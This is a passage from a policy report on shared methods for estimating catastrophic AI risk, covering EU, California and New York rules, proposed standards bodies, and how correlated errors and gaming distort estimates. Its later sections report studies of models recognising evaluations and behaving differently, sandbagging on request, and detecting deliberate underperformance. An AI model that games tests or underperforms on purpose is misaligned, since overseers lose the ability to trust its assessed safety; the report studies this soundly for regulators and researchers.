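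SecureBio (2026) says it will use existing tests such as its Virology Capabilities Test, write new ones to fill gaps, and measure how human experts perform on them. The experts' scores would give every AI model the same point of comparison, but measuring how much a model helps an attacker in practice would still take a laboratory trial like Active Site's.

The consultancy Technopolis Group won the contract for sociotechnical risks, together with partners including the Dutch research organization TNO and Algorithm Audit. Its project started in January 2026 and runs to the end of 2028. Both teams were still in the first year of their contracts in late 2026.

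The arrangement resembles the NRC's use of its own plant models to check owners' risk studies. The scenarios are meant to help the AI Office enforce the Act, and the Code does not oblige developers to use them. If the AI Office tests two companies' models with the same tools, it could use both results in one risk model, which it could not do with either company's report. But because developers set their own tiers under the Code, a model could fall below its developer's tier but above the AI Office's threshold.

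Keeping the tests private prevents developers from training models on the questions, but it also prevents outsiders from finding faults like those in the Intercode hacking tasks, so the contractors' own checks matter more. SecureBio had already won a contract to develop biological tests for the US government, so similar results on American and European tests may partly reflect a common author.

The AI Office is also still deciding who may test models for developers. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop, tentatively set for July, on how independent and how qualified outside evaluators must be. The Code already requires evaluators with expertise in the risk and no financial dependence on the developer. A developer that searches properly and finds no suitable evaluator may go ahead without one, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty.

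In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a detailed interpretation of another part of the Code, on responsibility for risk within a company. It includes a checklist for dividing four roles: overseeing risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. Under the Code, companies can meet the requirement partly by giving responsibility for risk assessment to an executive who does not also run research or product development. German banks lowered their risk estimates when their capital requirements depended on them, so this separation seems sensible. It is only a partial remedy, because the executive still works for the company that wants to release the model.

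### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier AI model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyber attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

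This definition leaves out some harms that the EU's Code might include. If criminals used an AI model to carry out 1,000 ransomware attacks that each cost $5 million, the total damage would be $5 billion. The definition would not cover this harm, because no single incident comes near $1 billion and humans directed the attacks. The Code lists the scaling up of attacks as a possible source of systemic cyber risk. Two accurate reports about the same model could therefore reach opposite conclusions under the two regimes.

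SB 53 also gives no probability at which a risk becomes "material", although it specifies the size of the harm. A developer that estimates a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a billion-dollar incident would have to decide for itself whether that risk is material, as would a developer that estimates 1 in 100.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risk, and to summarize their assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of risks from internal use of their models. The law lets companies design their own risk management and lets government bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), which is named for this approach, argues that acting too early can lock in bad policies while waiting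 can leave the public exposed, and that SB 53 should produce evidence for better rules later.

There is a fair argument for leaving the method open at first, but the evidence will be less useful if every company produces it differently, as the NRC found when it compared 75 plant studies. California will have to decide how detailed the frameworks should be. It could ask every developer for the same basic facts without requiring the same calculation.

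New York's legislature originally set the harm threshold in its RAISE Act at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, then amended the law to follow California's more closely. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It does not prescribe a method for estimating risk either. Illinois has adopted a similar framework, according to Singer and colleagues.

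### One report for three regimes

Companies use their most capable AI models internally for weeks or months before releasing them publicly. Anthropic, for example, used Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it. The Code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all require developers to report on the risks of such use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, proposes a single report that would satisfy all three. They wrote it for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

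In the guide's account, internal use leads to harm only when three risk factors coincide with at least one of two threat vectors, one of which is a malicious insider. The guide lists indicators to report for each combination, usually only for the most capable or riskiest internal model. A developer would write a new report, including an argument that the model is safe to use, whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Developers would share most of the indicators about insiders confidentially with regulators.

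METR (2025) offers a similar aid for safety frameworks, a template based mainly on the Code that combines sample wording with blank sections for the company to fill in. Such formats save work and make it obvious when a developer has left something out.

Even when developers answer the same question, their answers may not be equivalent. Suppose two developers each report the share of their AI model's actions that they monitor. Each model takes a million actions a day, 600,000 of them while writing code, and each developer monitors 570,000 of those coding actions and nothing else. One developer might count only coding actions and report 95%, while the other might count all actions and report 57%.

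A precise definition would fix that, but the regulator would still want to know how likely the 430,000 unmonitored actions are to cause a catastrophe. Two developers could enter the same 57% and give estimates of that likelihood that differ by a factor of 100.

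## Who should own and update a shared method

A shared method for estimating risk needs an owner to define which actions count and to change that definition when it stops working. Without one, a figure such as 57% cannot mean the same thing at two developers. By December 2026, regulators, companies and scientists had each claimed part of this job, but nobody owned a complete method that all the main developers used.

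### Five duties

An owner chooses the scenarios, sets the baselines, approves changes, settles disputes and withdraws a method that has failed. SaferAI's ransomware scenario illustrates each of these tasks.

| Duty | A decision the owner might face | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|
| Choose scenarios | Whether to add attacks that AI agents run without people | Developers assess different sets of attacks |
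| Fix baselines | How much harm ransomware groups do each year without AI | The same AI model adds $10 million by one estimate and $40 million by another |
| Approve changes | Whether a new police report justifies a higher number of groups | Developers adopt the new figure at different times |
| Settle disputes | Whether attackers need both of two techniques or only one | One team puts the step's chance of success at 6%, another at 44% |
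| Withdraw a method | Whether to drop a benchmark that AI models have saturated | Developers keep reporting scores that no longer distinguish their AI models |

Withdrawing a method is the owner's most disruptive duty because developers and regulators have already acted on the results. Suppose the risk threshold is $20 million in added harm, and the owner learns that a shared baseline was ten times too low. Correcting the baseline puts every AI model with an estimate above $2 million over the threshold. The owner can find those models only if it has kept each estimate and recorded which version of the method produced it.

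The method's owner also gains some power over which AI models pass. A government that wants to approve a model can lower the estimated number of attackers, which few people outside the field will notice, instead of openly raising the threshold. It is safer if the body that sets the threshold does not also control the parameters, or at least has to publish and explain every change.

One risk model may not be enough. Jackson and colleagues point out that a risk model used to decide whether an AI model has crossed a threshold should be clearest near that threshold, while one used to choose safeguards has to describe the causes of harm correctly.

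### Regulators

A regulator can make every developer use the same method and hand over the necessary data. The EU's AI Office is the nearest example, since it receives unredacted reports and pays contractors to write scenarios and thresholds. California may go further. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that the state, rather than companies, should set baseline standards for all AI developers. According to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would also require independent testing from training through deployment and could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

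Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on 30 November for mandatory risk assessments, government-approved testing and outside audits that could block a release. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, reports that Amodei wants federal law to set minimum safeguards and states to add stricter ones where necessary. States can be stricter and still keep risk estimates comparable if they change only the threshold. For example, if the federal government limited added harm to $20 million and California limited it to $10 million, both could use the same risk estimate. But if California also assumed more attackers, the same AI model would have two different estimates.

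*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, August 2026) proposes a federal regulator whose standards could never fall below a level already set. It would also let the government step in when an imminent threat outpaces the standards, subject to prompt court review. The rule against lowering standards makes sense for safeguards but would be harmful if applied to risk estimates. If better data cut a baseline from $80 million to $20 million, every developer's estimate would fall by three quarters. An owner barred from making such corrections could fix errors that understate risk but not errors that overstate it.

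The main argument against having a regulator own the method is political. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is the part of the US Department of Commerce that tests frontier AI models. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed strengthening CAISI in a blueprint, on which the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) commented. A month later, CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months in the post, which left federal oversight of AI without a permanent head, according to Stanciuc (2026). The White House also considered a joint public and private regulator and drafted an executive order for it. The plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, according to 李 (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by The Information.

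Regulators can also be slow for better reasons, such as public consultation, which lets outsiders find mistakes. But consultation may oblige a regulator to keep using a model it already knows is wrong, as Michael Barr warned about the Fed's stress tests.

### Standards societies

A society such as ASME lets engineers, companies and officials write requirements together, and a regulator can then adopt them with exceptions. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, interviewed 50 experts on AI standards to see whether this would work for advanced AI. The experts credited international standards bodies with strong reputations, sound processes and broad representation, but saw problems with participation, adoption by companies, questions of value, and the speed of the technology. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that these bodies should standardize well-established matters,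 which they call "trailing-edge", and leave the newest technical questions to partner organizations.

A risk method's definitions, report template and rules for combining experts' estimates could stay the same for years, but its estimate of how many criminals a newly released AI model draws into ransomware would need more frequent updates. A society could therefore own the rules while a faster body owned the numbers.

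The case for waiting is that AI has only a few fully worked estimates, whereas ASME's drafters could learn from 75 plant studies. A society that wrote detailed requirements now might make one team's habits the standard for everyone. The NRC's advisers answered this concern by proposing to set criteria and leave the methods open, but they also insisted on peer review. California has begun to organize the reviewers. Newsom ordered state agencies to carry out two new laws faster, one (SB 813) for independent organizations that verify the safety of AI models and another (AB 1405) for a public register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. If each verifier used its own method, however, a developer could look for the most lenient one.

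### Bodies run by the developers

Developers know their AI models best and can afford to maintain a shared method. They also suffer from one another's mistakes, as the American nuclear industry did after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, and that December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to improve safety. The Live Science opinion article *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* recommends that AI companies take the same step. Because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could still order any plant to close, this precedent better supports an industry body that works alongside a regulator than one that replaces it.

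In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body that would vet frontier AI models before release. It could also slow the industry down if necessary, according to Constantin's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026). Hassabis modeled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves. He expected industry to provide most of the funding, because large-scale testing needs scarce experts and a lot of computing power. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies planned to go ahead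 without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

The companies tentatively call the planned body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to 李, it would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how developers should fulfill their voluntary commitments, and accredit independent auditors. It would also set the standards and benchmarks that decide which AI models need evaluation. These functions would support the tests used in a risk estimate and the auditors who check it. But the list does not include scenarios, baselines or expert judgment, so two developers could satisfy the authority and still publish estimates that nobody can compare.

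In September the working group had not settled whether the authority would test AI models itself or how it would divide that work with CAISI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that the companies had not set out the authority's enforcement powers. FINRA is in a more secure position because it answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and most brokers must belong to it.

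Competitors suspect that a standards body founded by leading developers would protect its founders. Meta and many developers of open models would probably be exempt from the first round of evaluations, but some in the industry fear that these developers would also have little say in the standards. The head of the Canadian developer Cohere accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. When Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust exemption so that developers could coordinate on safety standards, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

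The companies have a short commercial lead to defend. Mozilla estimated in September that open models trailed the best closed American ones by just over four months. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute accepts that many of the safety concerns are sincere but describes the leading developers as vulnerable to cheaper rivals. Their commercial interest is a good reason to give non-members a vote and to publish the reasons for each rule, though it does not prove that the authority's standards would be biased.

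The Frontier Model Forum has drafted its own scale, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. A jailbreak is a prompt or other trick that gets an AI model to ignore its safeguards. The framework's baseline moves as models improve, so a rating can change even if the jailbreak stays the same. In an invented example, a jailbreak helps attackers with 60 of 100 steps in an attack, and freely available AI models already help with 20, so the jailbreak adds 40. A year later the free models help with 50 steps, so the same jailbreak adds only 10, although attackers who use it still get help with 60. The lower figure is right for a developer choosing which flaw to repair first, but it would mislead a regulator who wanted to know whether attackers were becoming more dangerous. Industry ownership is also awkward because the owner's members build many of the AI models that move the baseline. Publishing each rating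 against a fixed baseline as well would solve much of the problem.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence leaves even more to each company. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI.) Executives of six companies signed the one-page accord on 29 September, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of controls and audits, all voluntary. CNA (2026) reported that officials met representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on 3 December to set dates. By 31 December the companies are to form internal teams, hire external auditors and announce how they will introduce controls that stop AI models from accessing systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will aim to have independent board committees review their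 compliance.

The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards. These milestones concern each company's own controls, so all six companies could meet every deadline and still each assess risk differently.

### A panel like the IPCC

Developers, universities and government institutes would build their own risk models, and a scientific panel would assess the results together, as the IPCC does for climate. The panel would not need to impose one method, but it could advise users to discount some risk models, as the IPCC did with the climate models that simulated warming that was too fast.

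Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants saw the appeal of an AI panel modeled on the IPCC but also knew the IPCC's weaknesses. The IPCC works by consensus, which exposes it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates, and its reports have tended to understate the pace of climate change compared with the upper range of projections. An AI panel would face similar pressure from developers and from governments that want their own companies to lead. Participants also noted that a large, open process can earn trust but makes agreement harder, and that a small group of specialists may work faster but struggle to get the information it needs.

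Access is a serious problem for any panel because a panel can assess only the AI models that developers show it. The UK's AI Security Institute is one of the most experienced government testers and belongs to the international network that issued guidance on good testing practice in July. Yet until 11 October 2026, the Trump administration blocked American developers from giving the institute early access to their models for safety tests.

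Two days after that block ended, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a new international body. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, it would set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyber attacks and keep a register of serious incidents. The proposed body is closer to a standards body than to the IPCC, but its register could help a panel by starting to supply the failure records that AI risk models lack.

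In November, six countries, including Canada and France, and ten companies signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, promising to develop and follow common technical standards. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed, and it is unclear how anyone will enforce the promises, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Anthropic and OpenAI are involved in the Paris call, the Accord and the planned Standards Authority. Google is involved in the Accord and the Authority, and Meta only in the Accord. A shared method owned by any one of the three would therefore leave out a different set of developers.

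### Builders, challengers and auditors

Different bodies could also share the work. At the workshop, some participants argued that developers should have to build at least the basic risk models, and that outside evaluators should then test, challenge or extend them using their own information. This puts the burden on the companies that profit from the AI models. However, evaluators who start from a developer's numbers may stay too close to them. SaferAI's team had the same worry when it gave its reviewers finished risk models. Evaluators could guard against this by making a rough estimate before they see the developer's.

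Participants also thought that no organization should help a developer with its assessments and later audit them. Jackson and colleagues suggest research on assigning evaluators at random, so that a developer could not pick a friendly one. Such rules, however, shrink a pool of experts that is already small. The reported candidates for scientific adviser to the Standards Authority include Beth Barnes, the head of METR, although the working group had not yet approached everyone on its list. If she took the post, the authority would need a rule to keep her out of decisions about METR's tests.

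Participants favoured tiered disclosure. The public would see the general findings, while trusted technical bodies would also see detailed scenarios and parameters that might help an attacker. Some thought a risk model's structure is often more useful to share than its numbers, which are more sensitive and transfer less well between settings. That may be true for other analysts, but a regulator comparing developers' estimates needs the numbers, so it would have to be in the tier with fuller access.

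Developers might still withhold a scenario they cannot yet remedy, since disclosing it could bring lawsuits or bad publicity. Participants proposed legal protection for good-faith disclosures. They also wanted a neutral body outside government and industry to receive reports, and cited the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because airlines hesitated to share data directly with regulators.

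### When to change the method

Frontier AI models change much faster than any of the methods that might serve as a pattern.

| What changes | From and to | Time |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear risk standard | 2013 edition to the 2022 rewrite | 9 years |
| Edition on which the NRC bases its guide | 2009 edition, still in use in March 2025 | About 16 years |
| CMIP's future scenarios | First planning meeting in June 2023 to published design in April 2026 | 34 months |
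| EU Code of Practice | Longest interval between reviews | 2 years |
| OpenAI's most capable public AI model | METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 to the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September | 2 to 3 months |

Nuclear engineers and climate scientists can go years between updates to their shared methods because a reactor changes little in nine years and the physics of the atmosphere does not change at all. AI risk analysts cannot wait that long because frontier models change too quickly. Amodei has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help build its successor. Even with a 90-day wait, developers could build 11 generations of models in the time it took to design the climate scenarios.

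The workshop reached no consensus on how often to update a risk model. Participants generally agreed that new evidence should prompt an update, and that a calendar alone would be too slow in some periods and wasteful in others. Jackson and colleagues list four plausible triggers:

- A developer releases a significantly more capable AI model.
- Investigators document a new kind of attack campaign.
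- Testers publish results from a new capability evaluation.
- A core assumption of the risk model turns out to be false.

To notice the last of these, the owner has to record the assumption behind each parameter, the evidence for it and how confident the analysts were. SaferAI's cyber estimates, for example, assume that determined attackers can get full use of an AI model despite its safeguards. If tests showed that one developer's safeguards held, the owner would know which parameters to revise. Incident reports and records of how people use AI models could provide other warnings, but only if developers share them. The participants doubted that the people who build risk models and test AI models had the resources to keep up.

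Someone has to judge whether a trigger has been met, and a developer whose estimate would rise has a reason to argue that nothing important has changed. The method's owner should therefore define in advance what counts as "significantly more capable", for instance a certain gain on an agreed benchmark. The owner could also hold a yearly review, in case nobody reports a change that should have prompted an update.

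Frequent updates make estimates from different dates harder to compare. Suppose that in January developer A's AI model raises attackers' success rate by half, which adds $10 million to a baseline of $20 million. In June the police report more attacks, and the method's owner raises the baseline to $30 million. Developer B's model then raises the success rate by 40%, which adds $12 million. B's model looks riskier than A's, although A's would add $15 million if measured against the June baseline.

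The owner can prevent this by assessing one reference AI model under every version of the method, much as CMIP repeats its core experiments in each phase. If the estimate for the reference model rises from $8 million to $12 million, readers can multiply A's old figure by 1.5 to get $15 million. This works after a change of baseline, which moves every estimate by the same factor. It fails when the owner adds a scenario, because one AI model may help with the new attack far more than another, so A's developer has to repeat the assessment.

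## Correlated error and gaming when every developer uses one method

A mistake in a shared baseline changes every estimate by the same factor, so comparing the estimates will not reveal the mistake, however many developers there are. A common method also gives every developer the same target, and developers may find ways to meet it without making their AI models safer.

### How much five estimates are worth

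Suppose five teams estimate the yearly harm from one AI model, and each estimate is typically wrong by one order of magnitude, a factor of ten in either direction. Averaging helps if the teams make different mistakes, since a figure that is too high offsets one that is too low. It does nothing about a mistake that all five make. If the errors of every pair of teams have the same correlation ρ, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones, then

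variance of the average = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ N)

Here N is the number of estimates, σ is the standard deviation of each one in orders of magnitude, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Averaging divides the independent part of the variance by N but doesn't reduce the shared part. With five estimates and a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the average is (0.8 + 0.2 ÷ 5)σ², or 0.84σ², so its standard deviation is 0.92σ. If the errors were independent, it would be 0.45σ.

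| Correlation | Error in the average of five estimates | Number of independent estimates that would do as well | Error in the gap between two estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 (a factor of 2.8) | 5 | 1.41 (a factor of 26) |
| 0.4 | 0.72 (a factor of 5.3) | 1.9 | 1.10 (a factor of 12) |
| 0.8 | 0.92 (a factor of 8.3) | 1.2 | 0.63 (a factor of 4.3) |
| 1 | 1 (a factor of 10) | 1 | 0 |

The last column applies when two developers each assess their own AI model. Its variance is 2σ² × (1 − ρ), because a shared error cancels when a reader compares the two figures. Harmonization raises the correlation, which makes the comparison between developers more precise but their combined evidence about the size of the risk less precise. The shared error cancels only if it affects both AI models by the same factor.

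Adding more teams hardly reduces the error. At a correlation of 0.8, a hundred estimates still leave an error of 0.90. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, calculated such limits for estimates with normally distributed errors and found them "remarkably low".

The correlation is also hard to see in the estimates themselves. At 0.8, the five estimates would differ from their average by only about 0.45, because the shared error moves them all together. An analyst who assumed independence would divide 0.45 by the square root of five and conclude that the average was good to within a factor of 1.6, when the correct factor is 8.3. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, reviewed expert panels whose answers analysts could later check and found that agreement among the experts did not predict the panel's performance.

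### What developers would share

In a simple case, the correlation between developers' errors equals the share of the error variance that comes from common inputs. Suppose five inputs contribute equally to the error variance in an AI risk estimate: the baseline, the list of scenarios, the benchmark, the experts and the developer's own testing. If developers share everything except the testing, the correlation is 0.8.

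| Shared input | Mistake that every estimate could contain | Evidence that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Too few attacks, because victims hide them | Insurance claims or surveys of victims |
| Scenario list | No scenario for an attack that only AI makes possible | Incidents that fit none of the scenarios |
| Benchmark | Puzzle scores that say little about real attacks | Trials with people attempting realistic tasks |
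| Small pool of experts | The same view of how useful AI is to criminals | Forecasts scored against trial results |
| Language models acting as experts | A misconception common in their training data | Human experts who answer separately |

SaferAI refined its list of nine cyber scenarios with four cybersecurity experts, and one specialist reviewed each baseline. That is a reasonable number of experts for what Murray and colleagues present as a first attempt. But if every developer adopted the list, the whole industry's cyber estimates would rest on the judgment of those few people.

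Language models built by different companies can make the same mistakes, so their opinions are not fully independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. On a larger leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, but the more accurate models also made similar mistakes even when their makers and designs differed. Faulty answer keys may explain part of this, because models that correctly answer a wrongly marked question are counted as sharing an error.

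A majority vote does not remove correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote did not always select it.

Forecasts are closer to what a risk model needs. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 yes-or-no events whose outcomes were already settled. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, which would make the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, so three people would be worth roughly two. The models' figure probably overstates their shared misconceptions, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for everyone.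 Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have a correlation of 1 without sharing any belief about the events. The study is also a single-author preprint, and newer models have replaced the ones it tested. Still, developers who used different language models as their experts should not count the answers as independent opinions.

### How a published method can be gamed

A developer can make its estimate look better than its AI model deserves in three steps:

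1. The method's owner publishes how a test score converts into estimated risk.
2. The developer finds that it can change the score more cheaply than it can reduce the risk.
3. The score changes, the risk does not, and the estimate moves away from the truth.

Suppose a published table shows that an AI model that solves 60% of a hacking benchmark raises attackers' success rate from 2% to 5%, and one that solves 40% raises it to 3%. With 200 attempts a year and $5 million of harm per success, the first model adds $30 million of harm a year and the second adds $10 million. If the risk threshold is $20 million, a developer whose model solves 60% could spend a year on better safeguards, or it could leave hacking puzzles out of the next training run. If the score then falls to 40%, the new model passes. But if criminals mostly use the model to write malware and phishing emails, and it does that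 as well as before, the true added harm is still about $30 million a year.

A developer can lower its score without being dishonest, since removing hacking material from training data is a real safety measure. An outsider could not tell from the score alone whether the removal had reduced the danger or only the score. German banks' default estimates likewise fell once the estimates were used to set capital requirements, with no sign that staff had edited the numbers. The conversion table depends on the experts' belief that an AI model that can solve a hard puzzle can also do related things. That belief is reasonable until developers start training with the table in mind. If several do so, their estimates all become too low at once, and gaming becomes another source of correlated error.

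Keeping the table secret would make gaming harder, but Murray and colleagues want to publish specific numbers so that experts can pinpoint where they disagree. The Federal Reserve faced the same choice over its stress-test models. For AI risk, the case for publishing is stronger for now, because the numbers are new and probably contain mistakes that outsiders could find.

### Scores that change when the risk does not

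Distorted scores can make a risk estimate too high or too low. A higher score on a test of dangerous skills raises the estimated risk, so if a developer accidentally trained its model on the questions, the model would look more dangerous than it is. If the test measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, training on the questions makes the model look safer.

Spiro's forecasting study shows how hard it is to measure the effect of leaked answers. He flagged 27% of the questions as probably leaked because all three models had answered them correctly with extreme confidence. Without those questions, the models' average squared error rose by about a third. That does not prove leakage, since removing the questions a group got right with the most confidence always raises its average error. The flagged questions were also easier for human forecasters, whose error rose by about a fifth without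 them. Anyone who used past events to decide which language models to weight more heavily as experts would have the same difficulty separating skill from memory.

An AI model can also learn what tests look like without seeing the questions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Deckenbach and colleagues suggesting that models that learn about evaluations in training may act more safely, even if they never mention being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes a case closer to gaming, in which OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to act covertly. The training reduced covert behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from models recognizing the test.

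*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from ordinary use by showing them transcripts of both and asking which was which. Given one test and one real conversation, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76 to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each of the three American companies' families, the newest model did best. The transcripts included some from Cybench, the benchmark that supports SaferAI's estimates. Claude Opus 4.6 classed at least 95% of the Cybench transcripts as tests under one phrasing of the question, but only 60% under another.

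An earlier study had asked every model the same questions, which for some models missed up to 8 points of the ability that better-chosen questions revealed. Li and colleagues therefore used the same procedure to choose questions for every model but let the questions differ. Because results are sensitive to wording, a common method for testing dangerous skills could likewise standardize the rules for drawing out each AI model's ability instead of the prompts.

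Whether models act differently when they recognize a test is less clear. In *SayDo* (2026), researchers gave models hazardous tasks, including some in which the model controlled a simulated robot. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of the others. The other two open models also behaved unsafely less often when they showed suspicion. But the researchers saw no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated test and that the right response might be to refuse, then poured a liquid as instructed. Suspicion may not explain the difference in unsafe behavior, because the most obvious hazards may both arouse suspicion and discourage unsafe acts.

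Experiments that directly change a model's suspicion that it is being tested give mixed results. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more likely to misbehave in some staged scenarios when Anthropic suppressed its internal signs of test awareness. Knecht and colleagues edited the reasoning of several open models to add or remove remarks about being tested, and found at most small effects on the models' answers. The two results are compatible if a model can recognize a test and respond to it without saying so, because deleting the remark would not remove the recognition.

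Taken at face value, the DeepSeek figures mean that a test would understate unsafe behaviour by a factor of 1.6 at most, which is small compared with the other errors in a risk estimate. But a ratio measured on common lapses may not hold for rare, deliberate ones, and evaluators may be unable to give any figure for those. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the AI model appeared to recognize the evaluation. A common method needs a rule for such cases, since a missing result could otherwise count as a pass.

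Models can also score low on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers measured models' normal accuracy on a general knowledge test, then told the models to reach a particular lower score. Models that followed instructions well were better at this, and several commercial ones lowered their scores markedly. The experiment shows that models can do this on request, but it is not evidence that any developer has used the ability to pass a safety assessment.

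Deliberate underperformance is hard to detect. On 100 questions with four options each, a person who guesses every answer gets about 25 right. Someone who gets 10 right almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. Psychologists use this principle to detect patients who feign memory loss. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied it to small language models told to underperform and found that they favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. If the right answers are evenly spread, a model that always chooses the second option scores about 25, the same as a model that knows nothing.

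### Several risk models on common scenarios

The September 2026 workshop favoured keeping several risk models. To do this, an organizer would fix the scenario, the facts about the victim and the AI model's test results, and each team would use its own baseline, experts and way of combining the steps. In the example with five equal sources of error, the teams would then share two inputs instead of four, which would lower the correlation from 0.8 to 0.4. Five estimates would be equivalent to 1.9 independent ones instead of 1.2.

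That is a modest gain, and teams that borrow each other's data or experts would lose some of it, as climate modellers have by sharing code. Making the disagreement visible is more useful. The estimates would typically differ from their average by about 0.77 orders of magnitude instead of 0.45, so a regulator would be less likely to mistake a shared assumption for a well-established fact.

Jackson and colleagues suggest combining the results by Bayesian model averaging, which gives more weight to models that have predicted well. Weather forecasters have used this method successfully, but they can check their predictions every day. AI risk analysts could score their risk models only on parts of a scenario, such as how novices perform in a laboratory trial, and a good record on those parts is little evidence that a model's estimate of the number of attackers is accurate.

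Using several risk models also produces a range of estimates, while a risk threshold requires a yes-or-no answer. Suppose five teams estimate that an AI model adds $3 million, $8 million, $12 million, $25 million and $90 million of yearly harm, and the threshold is $20 million.

| Rule for reading the range | Figure | Verdict | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | $12m | Pass | Ignores how high the top estimates are |
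| Average | $27.6m | Fail | One team can decide the outcome |
| Second-highest | $25m | Fail | Depends on how many teams take part |
| Highest | $90m | Fail | Becomes stricter whenever another team joins |

The rules also differ in how easily a developer can influence them. If the developer supplied the middle estimate and cut it to $1 million, the median would fall to $8 million and the average to $25.4 million, but the highest estimate would not change. Using the highest estimate therefore protects best against a single understated figure, but it lets the most pessimistic team set the result.

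A regulator could instead pass an AI model only if every estimate is below the threshold, fail it only if every estimate is above, and otherwise ask for more evidence. But with a spread like this one, every AI model with a median estimate between $2.7 million and $80 million would need more evidence, and that could easily be most of them. Jackson and colleagues expect thresholds fixed in advance to require simpler and more repeatable risk models than exploratory research does. A regulator may therefore need one standard calculation for the verdict and use the others to decide how large a safety margin to add.

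### Hidden questions, rotating scenarios and floors

Using several risk models offers little protection against gaming if they all start from the same test score, because a developer that lowers its score lowers every estimate. Other remedies address the score itself.

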